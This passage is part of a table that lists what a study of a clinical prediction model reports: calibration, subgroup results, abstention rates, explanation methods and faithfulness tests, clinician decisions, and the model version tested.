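| Calibration | Predicted against observed risk, with the slope and intercept |
| Subgroups | The same counts for each group, with confidence intervals |
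| Abstention | The share of patients given no result, and accuracy both with and without them |
| Explanations | The method, its settings and comparison group, and any tests of faithfulness |
| Users | Clinicians' decisions with the prediction alone and with the explanation, including cases where the model was wrong |
| Version | Which version the researchers tested, and what the developer may change without a new study |
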